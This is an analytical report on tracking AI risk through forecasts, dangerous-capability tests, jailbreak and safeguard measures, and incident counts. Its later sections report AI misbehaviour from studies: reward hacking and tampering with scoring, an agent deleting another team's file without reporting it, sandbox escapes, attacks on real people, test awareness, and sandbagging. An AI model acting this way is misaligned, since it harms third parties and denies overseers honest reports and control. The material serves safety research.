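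Worms like WannaCry would probably do less damage today. Microsoft said it knew of no customers running Windows 10, then its newest system, who had been compromised by WannaCry, and security software has since become better at spotting unusual activity. A new worm would have to be more complex to do as much damage, so the skill needed to cause a disaster has been rising along with the skill AI supplies.

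### How quickly people and organisations change

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly against inferring AI's effects from its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that a technology changes society only as people build products with it, adopt them and reorganise their work, and that these stages take much longer than invention. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still thought that human and organisational change, more than capability, would determine the pace of its effects.

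GovAI's power-grid analysis partly supports them. The main obstacle it found to a $100 billion attack was coordinating many kinds of skill against dozens or hundreds of targets. A model that writes better code would not solve that organisational problem by itself.

The main reply is that autonomous agents remove some of the slow human steps. A hospital that adopts AI has to train staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal using an agent doesn't. The Center for AI Safety expects AI systems to carry out more and more of an attack by themselves. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) describes an early example that researchers built. Earlier worms each relied on one particular flaw, but this one picks a target and looks for any flaw it can use. An expert told Fortune that even smaller open-weight models were now good enough to run such a worm.

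The two arguments seem right about different harms. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strong when the harm depends on physical skill or on many people working together, as the laboratory trial and the grid study suggest. It is weaker for attacks carried out entirely through software. Slow organisations can also increase the harm, because the company that takes three months to install a patch is usually the one under attack.

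### What a low score can show

Low capability is stronger evidence that a model is safe than high capability is that it's dangerous. If a model can't do a task even at its best, it can't help anyone else do it, no matter how many people want help or how weak the defences are. This reasoning is called an inability argument. If the model can do the task, one condition for harm is met, but the others may not be.

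In 2025 METR judged that small further improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. In November it reached a similar judgment about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model's 50 per cent time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR saw no change in the model's design, training incentives or access that would matter for these risks. A model that fails about half the time on tasks of that length is unlikely to run a long research programme unaided.

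The argument works only if the low score reflects low ability. METR therefore used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found this unlikely but caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. Outside developers can raise a model's ability after its release. AISI spent two weeks working on a leading model's instructions and tools and raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

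The argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability covers only harms that require that ability. For example, a model that can't run a research programme can still write a fraudulent email that costs a firm $2 million.

Using test results to rule out danger also stops working as models improve. METR warned in the same progress report that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work, and by June 2026 it could not put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. In biology, according to METR's account of the laboratory trial, companies could use written tests to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests. A developer can still argue that such a model is safe, but it has to show that people can't get much practical help from the model or that the safeguards work.

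### Putting numbers on the chain

Some researchers replace the yes-or-no steps with quantities. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of cyberattack, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Then a more capable model comes out, and companies later get better at patching.

| Invented year | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Expected loss |
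|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $20 million |
| After the new model | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | $45 million |
| After better patching | 1,500 | 1% | 15 | $15 million |

The new model raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half. These increases multiply, so the loss more than doubles. Better patching then brings the loss below its starting point, although the model is still as capable and criminals are still making 1,500 attempts. Someone who tracked only the model's test scores or only the number of attempts would have missed this improvement.

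SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses the same multiplication in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
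3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI's contribution, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws many random values from the experts' ranges and produces a range for the total.

Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step, because no data connect scores to attacks. Murray and colleagues attempted this step in a pilot study with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Experts looked at what a model could solve and estimated the probabilities on which an attack would depend. SaferAI later asked nine cybersecurity experts to work through a full scenario in which criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They were typically told the hardest Cybench exercise that a model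 could solve and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a particular stage. Each expert gave a best guess with upper and lower bounds, discussed the answers with the others and then estimated again.

The experts' estimates of damage rose with AI capability, and so did their uncertainty. Estimated damage depended much more on a model's score on BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies have paid people to find, than on its Cybench score. The stages where attackers most often failed also changed once they had AI. So a benchmark that measures the main obstacle to an attack this year may measure a minor one next year.

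A numerical forecast is easier to check than a warning that risk will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, researchers can look for the faulty estimate. SaferAI has not yet tested its cyber models against real incidents. The models also hold defences constant and treat their quantities as independent of one another.

One critic of the method thinks experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI model to them and asked directly how much damage it would cause. If an attack proves profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total damage, but a chain of separate estimates leaves them out. The critic adds that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. Experts who agree on every part but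 disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that disagreement doesn't show up in the results because SaferAI chooses how to combine the parts.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. Separate estimates also show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which helps defenders decide where to spend money. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare them.

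### Worms, power cuts and epidemics

In their worm study, Halstead and Righetti divided the risk into attackers' capability, attackers' willingness and the damage from an attack, and also asked respondents about the risk as a whole.

Halstead and Righetti's model centres on what they call an "elite exploit", an attack that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. They think developing one is the main technical obstacle to a very damaging worm. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 respondents to imagine that AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months, and that anyone could download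 the AI without safeguards.

Under that assumption, the median expert estimated a 41 per cent chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the estimate without the assumption. The decomposed model estimated the extra damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The methods gave broadly similar results, and the baseline probability estimates were consistent with the historical record of about $1 billion a year.

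Asking directly about total damage worked less well. Assuming no improvement in AI, the median expert expected worms to cause about $15 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti found these totals implausibly high. A small chance of an enormous loss probably explains part of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance to losses of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. The critic of SaferAI's method may be right that experts know things a model omits, but the experts in this survey did better with a single, well-defined event than with a total.

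The grid study found no equivalent of the elite exploit. An attacker who wanted to cause $100 billion of damage would need many abilities at once, so no single test result would show that the danger had arrived. GovAI concluded that the scenario was a poor trigger for costly precautions, partly because AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to carry it out would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. It thought that attacks causing $10 billion of damage might provide more useful thresholds. A capability test is most informative about risk when a single missing ability holds attackers back. This may be becoming less true of worms, because the one Fortune described could combine many ordinary flaws instead of using an elite exploit.

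Forecasts of epidemics depend even more on judgment, because there are few past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two surveys. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the first, of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. In the second, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people before they learned the results of the 153-person laboratory trial, and 65 of them again afterwards. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from a lone attacker. The table lists these alongside the worm forecasts.

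| Harm | Assumed AI ability | Chance in a year without it | Chance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm causing at least $10 billion of damage (median expert) | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can build an elite exploit | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same worm (median superforecaster) | The same | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker (GovAI) | More science graduates can make a dangerous virus and plan an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% | about 7 times |
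| Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 (first survey, median expert) | Models reach certain results, such as matching a top team on a virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |
| Human-caused outbreak on a similar scale in 2028 (second survey, median forecaster) | Beginners with AI succeed in the laboratory five times as often as those without | 0.3% | 0.7% | about 2 times |

The rows describe different harms under different assumptions, so comparing their figures doesn't show which danger is greatest. In the second survey, a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated chance of an outbreak, presumably because an attacker also needs intent, materials and a way to spread the disease. After learning that the real trial had found no significant effect for beginners, the median forecaster lowered the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

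Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how much AI helps people. Parry and colleagues found that the median respondent had expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to finish the core laboratory tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the most. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey did not expect AI to give moderately skilled hackers elite exploits until the early 2030s, but Claude Mythos appeared within months of the survey. Halstead and Righetti now describe that forecast as conservative, and think it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already be enough to give such hackers elite exploits.

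## Tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour

Some evaluators start with a particular harm, identify the steps an AI system would have to take to cause it, and design a test for each step. General benchmarks broadly cover a subject, such as mathematics or programming, whether or not anyone could use the skill to do damage.

AISI built its RepliBench tests around one such harm, rogue replication. To replicate this way, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make it up), acquire computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and stay there. RepliBench has tasks for each stage, such as passing the identity checks that financial services use. On 11 of these tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI found that models did best at the early stages,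 such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and stay in place. A model must complete every stage to replicate, so the 60 per cent average makes the harm look closer than it is.

Other tests measure a model's safeguards or its propensity to misbehave.

### Hacking skill, measured in expert time

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. In each task in its "narrow" suite, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a cybersecurity expert. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Under these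 conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The pace did not necessarily change between November and February, because the estimates seem to cover different periods. The first starts in early 2023 and the second in late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

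The suite is almost too easy to measure what models can do. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a time horizon only because of the token limit, without which the models succeed too often.

The limit also keeps results comparable across models, but it makes them understate what models can do. AISI uses up to 100 million tokens in other experiments and thinks models would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a bigger token budget, so the series probably understates the abilities of new models more than those of old ones. A well-funded attacker would also use more than 2.5 million tokens.

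AISI tests models on longer attacks using mock company networks, which it calls "cyber ranges". One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version with the same name had never finished it, so a point on a chart can go out of date without any new release.

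These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI is adding active defences. Until then, the ranges show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a company that monitors its network.

### Biology and chemistry against expert scores

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with experts who have doctorates or similar experience. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which the experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. In biology, models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in 2022 and first outscored them in 2024. By 2025 the best model scored 60 per cent higher than the experts, which implies a mark of about 61 per cent.

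Experts scored 44 per cent on questions about fixing failed experiments, and the best models scored about 83 per cent. AISI also asks models to write laboratory instructions and marks them out of ten. A score below five means that the instructions lack something essential. Models first wrote feasible instructions in late 2024, and AISI tried out some of them in a laboratory to check the marks. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish. Designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish was still difficult for them.

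A fixed expert score is a good baseline, but this series will soon level off, because the experts scored 44 per cent and even a perfect score would be only 127 per cent higher. The laboratory trial with beginners also suggested that outscoring the experts means less than it might seem.

Anthropic uses a more open-ended exercise, which leaves more room for scores to rise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas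 were new.

Mowshowitz, who reviews each system card on his blog, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but objected that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have reached it. He also doubted that the tests would identify in advance the model that crosses the threshold, because each model improves only modestly on the last.

### The time it takes to get round safeguards

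AISI's safeguard series measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI compared a jailbreak that took 10 minutes and needed only a publicly known weakness with one that took seven hours and required the expert to invent a new attack. Of all the AI series, this one comes closest to HSE's idea of a leading indicator, because it tests whether a safeguard still works.

The comparison covers only two models, though, and both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI also warns that getting an answer out of a model may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use.

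Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up launched in December 2026, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds for each of 54 models. For biological weapons the figure is 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, however. If attempts were independent, 50 tries at 2.9 per cent would give a 77 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the account long before the fiftieth. Still, AISI's figures in hours are a better guide than a rate per attempt to whether a determined person could get through.

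### Do danger tests add anything to general capability?

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. It combined general benchmarks into one capability score for each of several dozen models and found that many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

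The same doubt applies to tests of dangerous abilities. If a model's general score predicts its hacking score, tracking hacking separately adds little. Progress on software tasks does seem to roughly predict how fast hacking ability grows. AISI calculated from METR's data that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking.

The hacking tests do add a description of what models can do. Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, showed that a model can work through a 32-step network attack. A software time horizon of some number of hours doesn't show this, and it is harder for defenders to act on.

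Persuasion fits the general pattern less well. AISI measured how far conversations with a model shifted people's political views. Larger models shifted them more, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size. Small open models with this training could rival much larger ones, so someone who judged them by general ability would have missed the danger. The training also made the models' claims less accurate.

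Safeguards and behaviour have the weakest link to capability. AISI found that general ability explained little of models' resistance to attack. Its later *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least sometimes, but that there was no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. *PropensityBench* had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the use of dangerous tools.

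Tests of dangerous abilities mostly add detail to a capability curve, while tests of safeguards and propensity add information that the curve doesn't contain.

### A rate that fell while ability rose

Anthropic's sandbox test is a clear example of propensity and capability moving in opposite directions. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and counted the scenarios in which a model used passwords or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

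Ability rose over the same months. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was better at finding software flaws. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the generation in between, on tasks with checkable answers. The new model would have looked more dangerous to a reader who saw only a capability curve and much safer to one who saw only the sandbox figures.

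Neither reading is complete, because total harm also depends on how often people use a model and how much damage each bad act does. The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If these rates carried over to ordinary use, and customers ran Mythos 5.2 about 13 times as often as Mythos 5, the number of such acts would be about the same. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, so they can't show whether the rates carry over.

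More capable models may also do more damage each time they misbehave. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far, meaning that it came closest to behaving as intended, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. It misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did.

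Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour has also changed independently of the rates. Anthropic raised it from very low to low with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The rating stayed at low for Mythos 5.2, despite the 3.1 per cent figure.

### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

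Gray Swan's tracker also measures "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Tampering with the scoring program counts as cheating, as does crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

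| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Some of the widest gaps are between models from the same company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for Hydrogen and Neon also differ by more than a factor of two, though the tracker lists them only six days apart. A buyer who knows the developer therefore still has to look up the rate for the specific model.

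The stakes in these scenarios are mostly low, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that the rates still bear on serious problems. Some evidence supports this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### How much of a cheating rate comes from the measurement

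*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists estimates of cheating on the Cybench benchmark that differ by a factor of more than 100. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs it reviewed, and another study found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks, audited each run, and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passes.

Part of the gap comes from using different denominators. Models in this study passed 41.5 per cent of attempts on average, and 26.1 per cent without cheating. Passes by cheating therefore made up about 15 per cent of all attempts but 37 per cent of passes. The rest of the gap comes from differences in models, test set-ups and detection methods. NIST cautioned that its numbers reflect what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

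The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and listed the forbidden methods and the penalty, the average rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which is arguably worse.

These audits affect capability scores too. The gap between 41.5 and 26.1 per cent means that more than a third of the apparent hacking ability was not the ability the test was meant to measure. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic had reported near-perfect Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating.

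*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection less of a judgment call, and the result should be the same whoever runs the test. However, the method can count only the shortcuts that someone thought to plant.

Tests of one agent at a time may also miss how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and over 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did when the cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A cheating rate of 1 or 2 per cent for a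 single agent could therefore be a poor guide to how a team of several hundred will behave, and companies increasingly use these models in such teams.

### When the model suspects a test

A low rate of bad behaviour is weaker evidence if the model thought it was in a test. In 96 per cent of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

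A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. Anthropic examines models' internal workings for signs that the suspicion affected a choice the model made. It found them in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one audit, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company does not report whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

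The omission matters a great deal for the low figures. A hypothetical model might suspect a test in 96 of 100 runs and misbehave in 3 of the 100, giving a published average of 3 per cent. If the suspicion makes no difference, the model probably misbehaves about 3 per cent of the time in real use too. But if all 3 bad runs were among the 4 in which it suspected nothing, its rate when unsuspecting is 75 per cent.

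After Mythos 5 took actions against real people during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed on whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

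When a model may think it is in a simulation, its bad behaviour is more reliable evidence than its good behaviour, because a model that attacks people in the mistaken belief that they are simulated is still dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

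A model that detects signs that it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by underperforming on purpose. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its earlier tests for models planning to do so unprompted and found none, although a few models detected the test and acted differently. The search relied on models' written reasoning, and AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

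### What developers report

InternetUA points out that most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, and developers choose what to publish. Independent work often depends on developers too. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Outside trackers fill only part of the gap. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks but lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. The cheating test covers 20 models, while the tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54. AISI tests many models but does not name them in its trends report, so outsiders cannot follow one developer's safeguards from year to year.

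### How danger tests fare on the four questions

Tests of the specific steps that lead to harm track danger better than general capability curves do, provided that attackers would take those steps. The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests tracks danger only when combined with how much the model is used and how much damage each act does.

These tests are weakest for comparisons over many years. AISI's hacking series will stay useful only while its token limit holds scores down, and its biology scores are approaching their ceiling. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which should keep its tracker useful for longer, but the tracker is only days old. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in Anthropic's results is easier to interpret than most changes because both models took the same test, though one may have been more likely to identify it as a possible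 test.

These tests provide the best early warning of the available series. In spring 2026, AISI was able to tell British organisations that hacking ability was growing faster than its earlier trend, before it knew how the new models would perform against defended targets. Evaluators can give less warning when they have less time to test. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, just as the models were becoming harder to measure. METR tested Mythos 5 on a minimal set of 38 tasks, which it chose for speed.

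Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. With better software around a model, AISI reached the same hacking score using about 13 per cent of the tokens, so an attacker with good tools could get the same result for much less money than a standard test implies. A more careful search for cheating also finds more of it, so a developer that audits its models thoroughly can look worse than one that barely checks.

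## Public counts of AI incidents

Public incident counts start with harm that somebody, usually a journalist, has already noticed. Stanford's AI Index draws on two such counts: the AI Incident Database, which people compile by hand, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the news. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database.

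### How an event gets into a count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Most submissions are news articles. Editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved, then group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Under their guide, an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so the total includes unproven allegations and events that hurt nobody.

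*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. One of the seven was the label for anonymous reports, and another was Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, who had supplied 23 per cent. The yearly total therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have. The database's editors accept in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some doubt about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable.

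The OECD takes its data from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm. Of about 1,000 AI events a day, some 10 to 30 get through (the OECD's description gives both figures).

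The MIT tracker adds no incidents of its own. At first, according to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. A separate request then graded the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong grades. In spot checks, the model's grade differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents. The scale now covers 13 kinds of harm and has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Harm Taxonomy*). The project reports that its tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting study.

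### Why the totals rose

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, but 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Both projects rely mainly on news and probably share many sources, so most of the tenfold gap must come from differences in their methods.

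Part of the rise is probably a real increase in harm. The number of incidents that the MIT tracker graded moderate or high in several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. That number would not have grown so fast if only trivial cases had been added. Reports of scams and disinformation have risen the most, and better and cheaper tools for making fake video are an obvious cause.

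More people also use AI, which would raise the total even if each use were as safe as before.

Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that more media scrutiny had also caused part of the rise. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so general reporting on AI has grown faster than reporting on its harms. This is weak evidence about harm in either direction, because journalists write about AI for many reasons besides its accidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some were losing coverage relative to others. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest in it.

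The January 2026 peak may partly reflect a single story. In late December an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let people make sexualised images of real women and children. By mid-January two governments had blocked the chatbot and a British regulator was investigating. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries, so a story that develops over weeks can be counted several times. It is unclear how much of the 435 this explains.

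Definitions have also changed or remained loose. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that discussions in 2024 produced no agreed standard for a "serious" incident. In September 2026 the front page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed two American police officers who had used a network of licence-plate readers to follow wives or girlfriends. A count of only failures of the AI itself would leave out both cases, because the officers did the stalking and the software only read the plates.

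Finally, editors keep adding incidents from past years. One of those police cases dates from 2022, and the same page listed a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. Editors have had less time to find events from the latest year, so the total for 2025 will probably grow. For the same reason, a rise in new entries does not necessarily mean a rise in new events. The database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and his later roundup. Editors added entries 37 per cent faster in the later period, but some of the events they added were years old.

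### Dividing by use

The 55 per cent rise in recorded incidents was also a rise per use only if use grew by less than 55 per cent. The most familiar measure of use is ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, the average was about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, or 2.6 times as many. Recorded incidents per million weekly users would then have fallen by about 40 per cent, from 1.06 to 0.63.

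Dividing the incident total by the number of ChatGPT users doesn't give a sound rate. Incidents involving driverless cars or police cameras have little to do with ChatGPT use, and the victim of a fake video may never have used AI. The calculation also assumes that the incident total is accurate. A usable rate would divide a type of harm by a measure of the AI use that can cause it.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for particular harms, borrowing the idea from epidemiology. The table compares 2025 with 2024 and adds the ChatGPT calculation.

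| Harm | Change in harm | Measure of use | Change in use | Harm per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1.55 times | ChatGPT's weekly users | 2.6 times | down about 40% |
| Driverless-car incidents reported to the US regulator | 1.9 times | Miles driven | 3.3 times | down about 42% |
| Chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm | 1.7 times | Conversations in which users sought support over self-harm | 3 times | down about 44% |

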